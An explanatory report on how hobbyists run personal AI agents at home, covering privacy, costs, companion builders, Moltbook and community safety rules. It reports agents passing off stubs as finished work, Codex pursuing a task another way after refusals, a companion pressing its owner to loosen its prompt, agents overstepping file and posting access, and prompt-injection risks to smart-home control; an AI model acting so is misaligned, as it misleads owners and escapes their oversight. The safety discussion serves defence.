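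In one example from the post, Home Assistant sends a picture from inside a coop to a model every five minutes to count the chickens. With a local model, the picture never leaves the house, which matters more for a front-door camera, whose images the same feature can describe. Local models have become good enough for this kind of work. In tests by one of the project's contributors, those that needed at least 8 GB of graphics memory performed nearly as well as the large cloud models. Home Assistant benefits from arguing for local control, since sales of its hardware and cloud subscriptions fund its development, but the option to use cloud models suggests that it isn't simply selling a way to avoid the cloud.

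People were running models at home for similar reasons before OpenClaw existed. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models on their own machines. The material dates from between March 2023 and January 2025. One member objected to sending personal data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data". Another used a model in therapy work and needed to keep patients' information private. A single researcher labelled all the material, and the forum mixes hobbyists with professionals, so the study is better evidence of which motives exist than of how common each one is.

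Arguments that running an agent at home protects privacy often don't distinguish between running the framework there and running the model there. TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* points out that with a commercial service such as ChatGPT Work, the user's files and prompts pass through servers that someone else controls. Installing OpenClaw on a Mac mini brings the framework and its memory files home, but prompts stay there only if the model runs there too. If the model is Claude, every prompt goes to Anthropic, along with whatever parts of the files and emails the framework puts into it. The Hugging Face researcher's Jetson mostly worked this way.

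*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) warns that running a model locally determines only where the computing happens. A prompt passes through several other pieces of software on its way to the model, and each may copy, keep or expose it. Several programs may also share one local model server.

Two users in Ma and colleagues' study reached opposite conclusions about OpenClaw's privacy. One praised its "Local-first control (your data stays yours)", and the other called it "the worst privacy nightmare". Both have a point, because an agent can keep its records on its owner's machine and still have permission to read all the owner's mail and send messages to anyone. A third user compromised by using local models for internal material only.

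### Getting away from a vendor

Local users want more than control over their data. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained that companies change their models without warning. An unannounced update had broken one member's working system, and another got wildly different answers to the same prompt. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it. Some members also disliked the safety filters on commercial models. One compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut", and others used models with the filters removed for horror stories or erotic role-play.

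OpenClaw offers a different kind of independence, since its users can switch between companies' models. The Hugging Face researcher tried switching but went back to Claude, finding that everything worked "dramatically better" with it, while OpenAI's Codex kept asking for permission to do trivial things. That was in February 2026, and newer models may compare differently. But the freedom to switch gives users little independence if only one company's model does the job well.

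### The bill and the upkeep

Avoiding subscriptions can be expensive. Anthropic didn't allow people to use its flat-rate subscriptions with OpenClaw at the time, so the Hugging Face researcher paid by the token and spent over $400 on Claude in a week. *Who is OpenClaw for?* repeats hearsay about setups that cost $500 to $2,000 a day.

The charges that annoyed Reddit users most were for work they hadn't asked for. One user discovered that the agent was making 48 heartbeat checks a day with a fairly expensive model, just to see whether anything was scheduled. These checks cost more than expected because the framework may send the model a long history, its memory files and its tool descriptions before the model can answer "nothing to do". If each check costs 75 cents, 25 of them overnight come to nearly $19. The Hugging Face researcher had heard of people losing $20 a night this way. Of the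 parts of an agent that Ma and colleagues tracked, users were least satisfied with the accounting of tokens and money, where their values were met in 35.3% of posts.

Many users responded by moving the expense elsewhere. Some bought fixed-price plans from other companies, and the Hugging Face researcher began sending simple tasks to cheaper models. Others run a model at home. One r/LocalLLaMA member worked out that processing eight billion tokens locally had cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online service. Another calculated that a new Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. These estimates are compatible because the first counts only electricity, while the second includes the computer. Local models are cheap for someone who already owns a suitable computer, which is partly why members felt free to experiment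 with them.

Saving money can also be the reason for starting. A Reddit user said an agent had built applications that would previously have cost $20 to $200 a month. Avoiding parking fines saves money too. But nobody seems to have compared how much a group of home users saves with how much it spends.

Other complaints in the Reddit study were about reliability, and users described failures that looked like success. One agent kept proposing a plan, received approval each time, and never began. Free models would sometimes "quietly ship you a stub and move on", delivering an empty shell of a program as though it were finished. In another setup, the framework switched to a backup model without showing an error, so the user didn't know which model was answering. People had to check whether the jobs they delegated had been done, which used up some of the time they had hoped to save. *A Week with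 OpenClaw* calls the work "constant babysitting". One Reddit user stopped installing updates because each one broke something that took hours to repair.

These users rarely quit after repeated failures. More often they tried another model, moved the agent to another computer or gave it easier work. Those who did quit had less reason to keep posting about OpenClaw, so the study may well undercount them.

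Others never got the agent running. Equitable access, the group that includes trouble with installation, had the lowest met rate in the table. That figure may be out of date, because the data end in April 2026 and TechSpot reported that OpenClaw 2.0 came out four months later with a simpler installer. Running a local model as well can make setup harder. Ahmed (2026) was still warning readers with modest hardware about this at the end of July, in *Setting up OpenClaw isn’t as straightforward as the internet wants you to*.

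### Empty calendars

During the rush to buy Mac minis, a joke went round about people with ordinary lives who spent $600 on a computer so that an agent could streamline their empty calendar and answer their two emails a week. In April 2026, misterchocolat asked in *Ask HN* who was using OpenClaw, saying they felt well connected to the AI world but didn't use the software or know anyone who did. One person replied that its loudest admirers rarely said what they used it for, and that a better or faster tool already seemed to exist for every use so far.

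Programmers object more specifically that a script on a timer can check a mailbox or a price for almost nothing, and does it the same way every time. *Who is OpenClaw for?* adds that technical people who want close control of a server would usually build their own tool, though it praises OpenClaw's way of managing a server through a chat app. For a fixed, repetitive job, the programmers are probably right. But OpenClaw wrote the script that made the parking payments, and it was a script of this kind. Someone who can't program may need the agent once, to write the script, and then no longer need a model that runs every half-hour.

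People who enjoy tinkering can accept the joke cheerfully. For some owners the setup is the hobby, so they don't need to weigh the hours it takes against the time saved. One defender argued that the people with two emails a week had chosen well, because they were learning how agents work while very little could go wrong. That defence is reasonable as long as the agent has no access to anything valuable, and it gets weaker each time the owner adds a debit card or a phone number.

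Some people want a working assistant but find that looking after one is a lot of work. A Reddit user who had helped other people repair their agents noticed that the agents that lasted belonged to people who could explain in one sentence what the agent was for.

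## Why do some people want the model to act for itself?

Some people value an agent for doing things that nobody told it to do, which the household with the year-long meal plan would probably consider a fault. Matt Schlicht, whose company sells AI shopping assistants, wanted his OpenClaw agent to have a purpose that was "more than just managing to-dos or answering emails", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box*. He had it build Moltbook, the social network for agents. Cyrus Clarke, who was working at the MIT Media Lab, said on Instagram that he wanted to give an agent "a physical presence instead of a to-do list". Other people have set up an email account so that an AI companion can have its own correspondence.

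### The same timer for different ends

The fullest evidence about such builders comes from Feng and colleagues, who read the code of twelve open-source projects and interviewed ten women with AI companions. Four of the projects are companions, which present the agent as a friend, partner or character. Four are assistants, including OpenClaw. Another, Letta Code, is meant for both uses, according to its documentation, and the last three are add-ons that supply memory or a timer. The researchers read code, prompts and settings but didn't run the programs, so they can show what a design permits but not how often a model does it. They picked the twelve for contrast from 93 candidates, so the counts don't describe personal agents in general.

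Companions and assistants use much the same parts. If the user doesn't open the program all afternoon, the heartbeat in pulse, a companion framework, wakes the model and prompts it to choose between exploring, making something, contacting the user and resting. Even if the model chooses rest, pulse saves a short note about the episode and includes it in later prompts, so the companion can mention its quiet afternoon the next day. Sentient, an assistant, uses the same idle hours to merge duplicate records about the user and resolve contradictions between them. OpenClaw has a similar optional job, called "dreaming", which moves recent notes into long-term memory without notifying anyone.

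The user sees neither process. Pulse's agent seems to her to have had a day of its own, and Sentient may give her different answers without explanation. A third program, dylan-heartbeat, writes diary entries about the times it didn't message the user, but the researchers found no code that gives the diary back to the model.

The programs also differ in what they store. GAIA, an assistant, instructs its model to record only what the user stated, so that the model's guesses aren't later treated as facts. Miru, a companion app, stores its model's impressions of the user, which the user may never have confirmed. Miru's prompt also tells the model that silence can mean restraint and a long absence can mean coldness. Someone who was busy for a week could therefore return to an agent whose prompt framed the absence as coldness.

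### What happens when the user says no

The assistants in the study need a useful reason to send an unrequested message, such as a reminder, while a companion may send one because some time has passed. Feng and colleagues suggest that declining a "thinking of you" message may feel more like rebuffing someone than switching off a feature. They infer this from the designs, and the interviews didn't test it.

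Some programs can block a message whatever the model outputs. Sentient's code holds notifications during quiet hours, and the code of N.E.K.O, a companion program, pauses contact after the user says goodbye. By contrast, dylan-heartbeat normally pushes whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model outputs a specific marker to stay silent. If the model wrote "she's probably asleep, I'll leave her alone" without the marker, the notification could wake the user.

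A refusal can also change what the program does later, with varying force:

| Program | Type | What follows a refusal | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O | Companion | The next invitation to a mini-game comes after a longer wait | Code |
| Leon | Assistant | Similar suggestions come less often | Code, once a model has judged that the reply was a refusal |
| GAIA | Assistant | The prompt asks the model not to repeat the offer | The model following the prompt |
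| Miru | Companion | The user's response goes into a record of the relationship | How the model later reads that record |

An assistant is not necessarily stricter about honoring a refusal than a companion is. N.E.K.O enforces the wait in code, while GAIA's limit is only advisory. Leon is in between, since its model could interpret "maybe later" either way. A user can't tell from the conversation alone which arrangement she has.

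### The wake-up and the choice

The ten women interviewed had built or modified such systems themselves, so they knew about the timers and memory files. Seven had a timer that woke the model without a message from them, and nine had given the agent tools that act on files, online services or devices. Feng and colleagues wanted to know whether understanding the mechanism made the agent seem less independent, and for these women it mostly didn't.

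The clearest example comes from a 26-year-old the study calls P10, who had no programming experience before she built her companion. She once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school, but didn't ask the agent to do anything about it. When a scheduled program later woke the agent, it searched the school's website. P10 was moved because she took the search as an attempt to find out what had once drawn her there. When the interviewers asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered the search, she said no, because the program only woke the agent, whereas "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

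The study's central finding is that people who build companions see the agent as independent where the code stops specifying what happens and the model's output determines it instead. Although P10 was responsible for the wake-up, she considered the choice that followed to be the agent's.

P10 was right that nobody, including her and the developers of her tools, had picked the school. But the model worked from text she had supplied, including the conversation in which she mentioned the regret, and it presumably had a description of itself as her partner. Given that material, a model is likely to follow up an old regret. This account leaves open whether the model wanted to do the search, and P10 may not have needed it to. Another participant, P1, said she knew that AI had no consciousness and that her agent still felt "more like a being with a soul".

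Feng and colleagues worry that this obscures who is responsible. A developer sets the default, a user switches on the timer, the model writes something, and the result looks like the agent's own decision. If dylan-heartbeat sends an unwanted message at night, the developer's choice to send by default may be the cause, but the user is likely to think their partner wanted to talk.

### Letters, wishes and a shorter prompt

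Once the women saw the agent as someone with preferences, several built things for it. P9 made what she called a desire system, a file for wishes that the agent might never be able to fulfil. She had begun with her own wishes in mind, and added the file after she came to regard Claude as her partner. "Otherwise, I could just have him generate what I wanted," she said. The agent rarely went back to the file. P8 was the only one of the ten who reported giving her agent an explicit option to decline a request.

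P10 connected an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals. Forwarding the messages by hand would have been much easier, but she wanted the companion to be able to keep some of its letters private from her. "These are all part of his own life," she said. The setup exhausted her and the companion used the account only a few times, but she didn't regret the work. It is unclear from the interview whether she ever read the letters or what technical limits there were on sending them.

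P3 deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every exchange, at what she called her agent's "strong suggestion". The agent had told her the prompt was too controlling and, in her retelling, that it was "as if I were writing an instruction manual for him". Her reading about how other users did things and her discussions of autonomy with the agent also influenced her. She kept the right to step in when the agent misused a tool or saved a wrong memory.

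Other limits came after something went wrong. P1's agent modified files on her computer and broke the connection it used for messages. When she found out, she changed its permissions so it could only read files. P9 generally let her agent write freely, until it disclosed her occupation in a forum post and she had the post deleted and revised.

All of this evidence comes from interviews with ten women from one social media platform, and nobody checked their descriptions of their systems. The study shows that people can understand how a heartbeat works and still see what the model does next as a choice, but it can't show how common that is. The researchers also didn't interview users of assistants, so it is unclear whether someone whose agent sorts invoices ever feels the same way.

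### Performing independence

Others give an agent freedom because they want to see what it does, or show other people. In April 2023 an anonymous builder ran Auto-GPT in the mode that doesn't ask for permission and named the result ChaosGPT. Its five goals included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapon, found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1961, and posted about it on Twitter. It also started a helper agent to research weapons, but the helper's model refused. The builder put a recording on YouTube. The agent could do little more than search, save notes and tweet, so the project was a weak test of danger. Its only purpose was to let an audience watch the agent pursue goals, all of which the builder had written.

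Truth Terminal, a bot from 2024, was closer to a character. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, had let two copies of Claude talk to each other, and they produced a mock religion based on an obscene internet joke. He then trained an open-weight model partly on his own chats with Claude and gave it an account on X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange in which the bot posted requests for funding. That October someone else created a cryptocurrency around the joke, the bot promoted it, and within weeks the coin was worth over $1 billion on paper. Although the bot's posts had large effects on other people's money, Ayrey approved them before they went out.

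### A body made of pins

Clarke's project at MIT is included only for comparison, because it is institutional research on a laboratory's equipment, although it uses the same software as hobbyists do. In a first-person Substack account, *I gave an AI a Body*, Clarke recalls that it began on a Friday evening when most people had gone home. The equipment was a shape display, a table-like grid of 900 pins that motors raise and lower one by one. According to Clarke's project page at the Media Lab, also titled *I Gave an AI a Body*, OpenClaw ran on a Mac mini with Claude Opus 4.5 as the model. It had access to the display's code and could write, compile and run new programs for the pins.

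Clarke told the agent only to discover who it was through this physical form, on its own terms. The agent's first program made all 900 pins rise and fall slowly, like breathing. Next the agent raised the outer ring of pins, which it described as feeling its edges. New movements took 30 to 45 seconds, mostly because the model took so long to respond, so the agent proposed a stock of ready-made gestures. The first six included "yes", "no" and "fear". Clarke then automated the process. The agent picks an emotion, generates several movements, records video of each, scores them for emotional authenticity and keeps the best one. It also keeps a journal. When Clarke set up a copy of the agent on a remote server, the original wrote the copy a letter about their shared identity.

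The agent still hadn't given itself a name by 20 March 2026. The project page stresses that Clarke prescribed no identity or behaviour, but the instruction to discover "who you are" through a physical form already supplies a self and a body, and human writing often treats breath as the first sign of life. It would be useful to give the same model the same pins and ask it to test the hardware, or to repeat the original instruction many times and count how often breathing came first. Clarke's planned controlled study will instead examine how people interpret the gestures. The first three videos drew over 12 million views, which is much better evidence that a body changes how people respond to AI than that it changes the nature of AI, as Clarke takes the views to confirm.

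### Watching agents talk

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 with the notice "Humans welcome to observe", which Hyde (2026) quotes in *Prophet bots*. Schlicht described it as somewhere for bots to spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind", according to Fortune (2026). An owner creates and verifies an account, usually gives the agent a few personality traits, and installs a skill that tells it to visit about every four hours. On each visit, the model reads some posts and may write one. Within days, the agents had a mock religion, Crustafarianism, and were posting manifestos about the end of humanity. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* attributes much of the early interest to the novelty of seeing models interact in public.

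People immediately argued over how much of it the agents had done by themselves. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, cites MIT Technology Review's verdict that it was "more puppetry than autonomy" and one industry executive's claim that nothing on the site happened without explicit human direction.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to tell which accounts were acting autonomously. An agent that posts on its heartbeat should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while a person who prompts it at odd moments should make the gaps uneven. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's gaps by their average. Gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give well over 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.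 The rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced started with a clearly autonomous account.

The 15.3% figure probably underestimates the share of agents that posted on their own schedule. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits would score about 0.7, which puts it in the unclear group. An agent with twenty gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours, because its owner shut a laptop for the weekend, would score about 1.5, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced. Some independent evidence supports Li's method. When the site came back from a 44-hour shutdown, every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but it doesn't show that the owners prompted the posts.

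Timing also can't show who chose the subject. An owner can tell an agent to promote a cryptocurrency at every heartbeat, and it will do so regularly. Wieczorek (2026), in *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, found that the science discussions often turned to the agents' own memory, learning and self-reflection. OpenClaw gives the model files about its identity and memory, and one of the standard files includes the instruction to "have opinions", so the topic and tone came partly from the prompt. The executive's claim still goes too far, because an agent on a heartbeat can write a post that nobody asked for or expected. P10's distinction fits Moltbook quite well, because people set up the occasion and much of the character, and the model produced the particular sentence.

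There was also less conversation than the screenshots suggested. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days. Half the posts that got a comment had one within about 34 seconds, but nearly all comments replied to the original post and few led to an exchange. Anger was the main emotion in only 63 posts, so the hostile manifestos were very unrepresentative. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that taking part barely changed what agents wrote and no lasting leaders or shared reference points emerged. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) examined more than 4 million posts and found some patterns familiar from human forums, such as a small share of posts getting most of the attention. But similar patterns can arise without the agents learning anything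 from one another.

Moltbook was fundamentally flawed as a social experiment because nobody recorded what each owner had told their agent to do. A security hole also let people post as any agent they liked. The site worked much better as entertainment and publicity. Meta bought it in March and hired Schlicht and his co-founder (Fortune, 2026).

### When the agent asks for more

An agent that expresses wishes will sometimes ask for more access. Feng and colleagues see a risk in P3's shortened prompt and in a remark by P10, who didn't want a camera but said she might reconsider if her agent strongly requested one. Neither caused any harm, but the researchers worry that the agent's expressed wishes had become a reason to change its limits, and that a companion could be designed to make such requests more persuasive.

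The concern applies even if the agent has no real wishes or secret plans. A model told to have desires will write some down, and its memory files then carry them into later rounds, where they read like a settled personality. An agent that reads a forum might also pick up a stranger's post saying that agents deserve fewer restrictions and repeat it to its owner as its own view. The owner may take that advice seriously if she sees the agent as a partner, even though she would ignore it from a stranger. Many limits on home agents are only sentences in a prompt, so she can remove one in seconds.

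The builders answer that they keep the final say. P6's agent can order a takeaway, but she has to confirm before it pays. P10 checks a tool's permissions before she mentions the tool to her agent. P1 stopped the file damage by changing a setting, which didn't require her agent's agreement. This evidence supports that limited claim. These women did overrule their agents, and in all ten interviews the most anyone did to accommodate an agent's wishes was shorten a prompt.

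Having the final say is less useful to an owner who learns what the agent did only afterwards. P9 intervened over the forum post only after it had disclosed her occupation. Her agent generally consulted her from then on, but the agreement was informal, and the study didn't establish that any code enforced it. P10 deliberately arranged not to see the letters, which went to real people who had no part in that arrangement. Feng and colleagues suggest that owners needn't read an agent's diary, but should always be able to inspect what it records about them and anything it does that affects outsiders, such as posting, messaging or spending. P10's email account wouldn't meet that standard unless she could open the outbox.

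Treating the agent as a partner can also lead an owner to share less with it. When the interviewers asked P10 whether a camera would be acceptable if the pictures never left her home, she said probably not, partly for privacy and partly because she wanted to "look my best in front of my partner".

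## What safety rules do these communities set for themselves?

Home Assistant has more written safety rules than the other projects, and its software enforces some of them. The owner keeps a list of the entities (things such as lamps, locks and door sensors) that Assist, the built-in voice assistant, may read or operate. The software limits a language model connected through Assist to the same list, so the model can't operate a lock that isn't on it.

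Limiting which devices Home Assistant's voice assistant can access is meant to keep voice commands from operating locks and garage doors by accident, according to Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist*. Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 8* (2024) gives the example of hiding a door's lock and exposing only the sensor that detects whether the door is closed. Someone in bed could then ask whether the door is closed without risking a misheard command unlocking it, although a closed door may still be unlocked.

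Schoutsen, in *AI is optional, privacy isn't*, published four guidelines in autumn 2025 for the Open Home Foundation, the non-profit behind Home Assistant, which he leads. The foundation promises never to put AI "in the critical path of a reliably functioning smart home", meaning the chain of parts that must all work before a light comes on. It also promises that every AI feature will stay off until the owner turns it on. (The other guidelines are about naming features after what they do and supporting every company's models.)

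Assist tries each command before the model does, so a simple request to turn on a light still works when the model is down. But the promise covers only what the foundation builds. Owners can still make their heating depend on an agent, and one person in *OpenClaw/ClawdBot on Home Assistant*, a thread on the project's forum, wanted an agent that would decide to heat the house when it detected the owner coming home.

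Members who build on Home Assistant give similar advice about locks. Curtis's *ZenOS-AI* (2026) presents a free package that gives a household agent memory and a map of the rooms. Curtis tells users to review permissions before exposing locks, garage doors, alarms or cameras, and not to treat the package as a safety-certified control system. An owner can set it to direct a guest to an exit when the smoke alarm goes off, but Curtis stresses that the package doesn't replace the alarm.

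### What the model gets by default

Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* says that "nothing is exposed to your voice assistant until you say so", but several owners report otherwise. In *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)*, one writes that Home Assistant exposed more than 300 entities by default. In *Assist: Don't expose newly added entities automatically to it*, another complains that Assist gets access to each new device. In *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, Linwood expected Assist to have no access to door locks, but found that it had access to one lock and not the other.

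The project's own code mostly supports the owners' account. Home Assistant's changelog for version 2023.4 mentions "default Assist exposed domains", which are kinds of device that Assist can use without the owner granting access to each one. In Home Assistant's test code from late 2024, turning on automatic exposure makes door sensors, temperature sensors and media players available, but not locks. That test uses Amazon's Alexa, for which automatic exposure is off by default. It seems to be on by default for Assist, since the workaround in the feature request is to turn it off in a hidden file.

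The default therefore seems to leave out locks but include much else. The test doesn't include a garage door, and it doesn't explain Linwood's lock. That case might be due to a different version, a changed setting, or Home Assistant classifying the lock as another kind of device. The advice page mentions a water valve that appears as an ordinary switch, so misclassification does happen. Anyone who connects a model to a house that has run Home Assistant for years should read the list first, because it may be long even if nobody has ever used the voice assistant.

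Owners often shorten the list for reasons other than safety. The owner with more than 300 exposed entities was running a small model at home, and the list filled its context window, so the model recited device names instead of answering questions. Cutting the list from 397 entities to 94 fixed the problem. Home Assistant's advice page also recommends exposing as few entities as possible, to save time and money.

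Being careful can also be tedious. *Bulk Exposing Entities To Assist* describes a new owner of a voice device who cautiously started by hiding every sensor. To add back the useful ones, the owner had to scroll through a small window and pick out 34 lights and 26 temperature and humidity sensors.

### Agents that bypass the list

The list limits only a model that goes through Assist. OpenClaw can also connect with a long-lived access token, a kind of password that lets a program use Home Assistant's controls directly. techartdev's *Security Risks & Disclaimer*, the security page for an add-on that runs OpenClaw inside Home Assistant, warns that the token grants broad access and works until someone revokes it. The page advises owners to provide a token only if a skill needs one, and to create a separate Home Assistant user with limited permissions for the agent.

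That second piece of advice may be impossible to follow properly. Forum members complain that Home Assistant has no role-based access, which would let an owner give each user different powers. "You get in or you don't," one wrote. Another suggested giving the agent a token from an account without administrator rights, which might make it mostly read-only, but hadn't tested this. A separate program, ClawBridge, offers finer control. According to *OpenClaw + ClawBridge + Home Assistant OS (HAOS) Supervisor Control vs Guard-Rail API*, it can set each entity to off, read, confirm or control. The confirm setting makes the agent wait for a person's approval.

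The forum thread on OpenClaw contains the clearest case of someone not following their own advice. A member had published instructions for connecting OpenClaw through Assist, so that it could use only selected entities. The member called this "the safe way, which I ignored personally", and had given the agent a full token instead. The member's reasons were that the agent used no skills from strangers and read only material its owner had chosen, and that the owner made a backup before changing anything important.

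This owner relied on the backup and skipped the limits. A backup can restore a broken dashboard or a deleted automation, but it can't undo a password leak or the risk from a door left open all afternoon. The add-on's security page ranks regular backups as low priority, below a separate user account and well below checking which entities are exposed.

Someone in the same thread, thinking nobody had mentioned it, warned in capitals that "OPENCLAW IS VULNERABLE TO PROMPT INJECTION ATTACKS" and said that an agent with internet access should have no access to anything personal, let alone control of a house. The person who wrote the main reply agreed about the danger but objected that a warning doesn't help people who are going to use the software anyway. An earlier example in the thread of what OpenClaw was good for was an agent that watches for an angry email from the boss, messages its sleeping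 owner, and turns up the television and opens the blinds if there is no reply after three minutes. The warning applies directly to this agent, because text written by someone else can trigger actions in the owner's bedroom.

Some of the reply's advice is only advisory in this report's sense. The reply recommends a rule in the agent's memory file against ever revealing passwords, but notes that prompt injection can get past the rule. It also suggests keeping passwords in files that scripts can read and telling the model not to open them. This is better because the password doesn't normally enter the prompt, but an agent that can run commands could still open the file. The reply also recommends denying small local models direct internet access because they are easier to fool. An owner who runs a model at home for privacy may therefore have to accept weaker protection against malicious text.

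In *The Future of Voice Security*, a forum member suggests that the agent controlling the house pass all web searches to a second agent. This helps if the second agent has no control over devices. However, the first agent still has to read the second one's answer, which could contain a malicious instruction from the web. The member also recommends checking what an attacker could do with each agent's permissions.

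Users of openHAB, a similar home-automation program, are just as divided. In *Openclaw*, a thread on the openHAB forum, one says they wouldn't currently trust OpenClaw with direct access to their home. Another simply told it "I want to integrate" and reports that everything works. A third, who had spent months building agents for openHAB with other tools, recommends strict checks on every input and a log of every change, because an agent that was sometimes extremely helpful also "broke stuff pretty badly" more than once.

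### Separate machines, accounts and wallets

The usual advice to OpenClaw users is to keep the agent away from their own files and accounts, which is one reason people bought Mac minis to run it on. Auth0, which sells login software, recommends running the agent in a virtual machine or container (a walled-off part of a computer) and giving it access to a single project folder.

One member of the Home Assistant forum limited an agent's access very thoroughly. The agent ran in a container that couldn't reach the owner's personal files. It had its own Gmail address and scheduled events by sending the owner calendar invitations, so it never needed permission to edit the calendar. It also had its own phone number and answered messages only from the owner's number. The member refused to give it a Home Assistant token. One remaining idea was weaker because it relied on the agent to follow an instruction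 to use only the devices on a particular dashboard.

A separate computer doesn't protect anything that the owner connects to it. If an agent on a new Mac mini can read its owner's main email account, a malicious email can reach the agent as easily as it could on an old laptop.

OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), part of the project's documentation, assumes that everyone who can give orders to an installation trusts one another. People who don't should use separate installations. A flatmate who can message the agent may therefore be able to use whatever access its owner gave it. An earlier version of the documentation tells users who find several problems to start with any chat channel that lets outsiders message an agent with tools.

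In early 2026 one of OpenClaw's maintainers, known as Shadow, warned on Discord that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who didn't understand how to run a command line. The warning makes sense, because someone who can't read a command can't judge whether to approve it. But the project hasn't treated command-line knowledge as a condition of use. The OpenClaw foundation later celebrated users who had never written code, and version 2.0 made installation easier for them. The member who gave the agent a full token clearly knew how to use a command line, so that knowledge isn't enough either.

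Rules about money seem to be mostly personal. A prepaid card, like the one Béchard's friend planned to use, caps the total loss, whereas confirming each payment works only if the owner reads the orders. Nobody seems to have counted how many home users do either, or how many use a separate machine or account.

### Asking for an independent stop

The best example of a safety norm on the Open Robotics forum comes from a reader's questions in the thread *Working on a New AgenticROS Physical AI ROS Robot*. The builder had posted a video of a tall robot on a small wheeled base. A reader named Julio, who works on similar machines, asked whether anything independent of the agent could refuse or stop a movement if the robot was tilting, going too fast or heading for an obstacle. He also asked whether the builder had capped the speed to keep the robot from tipping over, and what enforced the cap.

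A language model is too slow to be a robot's main protection against falling. Clarke's agent at MIT needed at least half a minute for each new movement, while a tall robot can tip over in about a second, so something much faster has to read the tilt sensor and cut the motors. A small program on the motor controller can do this without any information about the task, and it still works when the model is wrong about where the robot is.

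Julio also asked about a small reverse and turn the robot made after starting up. He couldn't tell whether it was a calibration routine or the agent acting on its instructions. If an experienced builder can't tell from a video, a visitor standing next to the robot probably can't either.

The builder presented the robot to specialists without mentioning an independent stop, and at least one of them expected to hear about one. The builder had not answered in the thread by October 2026, but people ignore forum questions for many reasons, so the silence isn't evidence that the robot lacked such a stop.

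*Controlling the Nero Robotic Arm with OpenClaw* contains more safety advice, including starting at low speed and using an emergency stop if something goes wrong, but relies on the model to pass it on. The tutorial's sample program follows only some of this advice. Its first movement turns one joint by a suitably small 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, but the program sets the speed to 80% of the maximum, and the accompanying reference notes use 100%.

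The sample also has a less obvious problem: after each movement, it waits up to three seconds for the arm to finish but never checks whether it did. An agent that adds more movements in the same pattern could send a command while the arm is still carrying out the previous one. Following the advice about low speed makes this more likely, because slow movements take longer.

The instructions also state that the skill only helps write code and that the user is responsible for running it. A user who runs the program by hand can read the warnings in the file first. But according to the tutorial, OpenClaw can control the arm automatically, so nobody would have to open the file. The tutorial has received one reply, a request for an architecture diagram.

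### Do people follow the advice?

The best figures on how people handle an agent's permission requests come from professionals. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. These practitioners mostly use coding agents such as Claude Code, which can ask before running a command or changing a file.

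Their stated preferences are quite cautious. Of those surveyed, 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files than to approve other requests, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. But 98.1% were more likely to grant read-only access, and 82.2% were more likely to allow work in an isolated environment. When experience or reputation had led them to trust the tool or its maker, 57.0% were more likely to grant permission.

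Their reports of what they do are less cautious:

| What practitioners reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Let agents run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |

People could choose more than one answer, so the same person may be counted in several rows. The researchers think the 33.6% who said they had become less careful is probably an underestimate, because people were describing their own behavior. One interviewee stopped paying attention after seeing many similar requests. Another sometimes bypassed permissions altogether and would "just hope it does the right thing".

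The survey didn't separately count people who switch approvals off. Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, but this doesn't show that they approve carelessly, since most requests may be harmless. A study by Yan, which they also cite, is more worrying. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

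Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent either. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach involved anything they had refused.

These results may not carry over to hobbyists. The sample came from professional contacts and online forums, and most respondents had at least six years of IT experience. Of those surveyed, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, which suggests they take more risks at home. Hobbyists also give agents different tasks. Sorting email is a common reason to run OpenClaw, but 58.9% of respondents would never let an agent have their email or other personal information.

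Hobbyists who leave an agent running have an additional problem, because somebody has to be there to approve its requests. An agent that wakes at 3 a.m. and needs to run a command must either wait until morning or already have permission. The tissue-culture builder skipped all permission requests, but could have allowed only the sensor readings and the log. An unattended agent needs limits that its owner sets in advance. Many owners seem to discover which limits they need only after something breaks, like the woman who made her companion's file access read-only after it had damaged her files.

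### How habits spread

When people copy working examples, they also copy the safety decisions in them. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and others, which found that skills are commonly copied and that people adapt the practical instructions but leave the rules about behaviour largely unchanged. This helps if the original had sensible rules, but it also means the Nero sample's 80% speed could end up in programs by people who never chose it.

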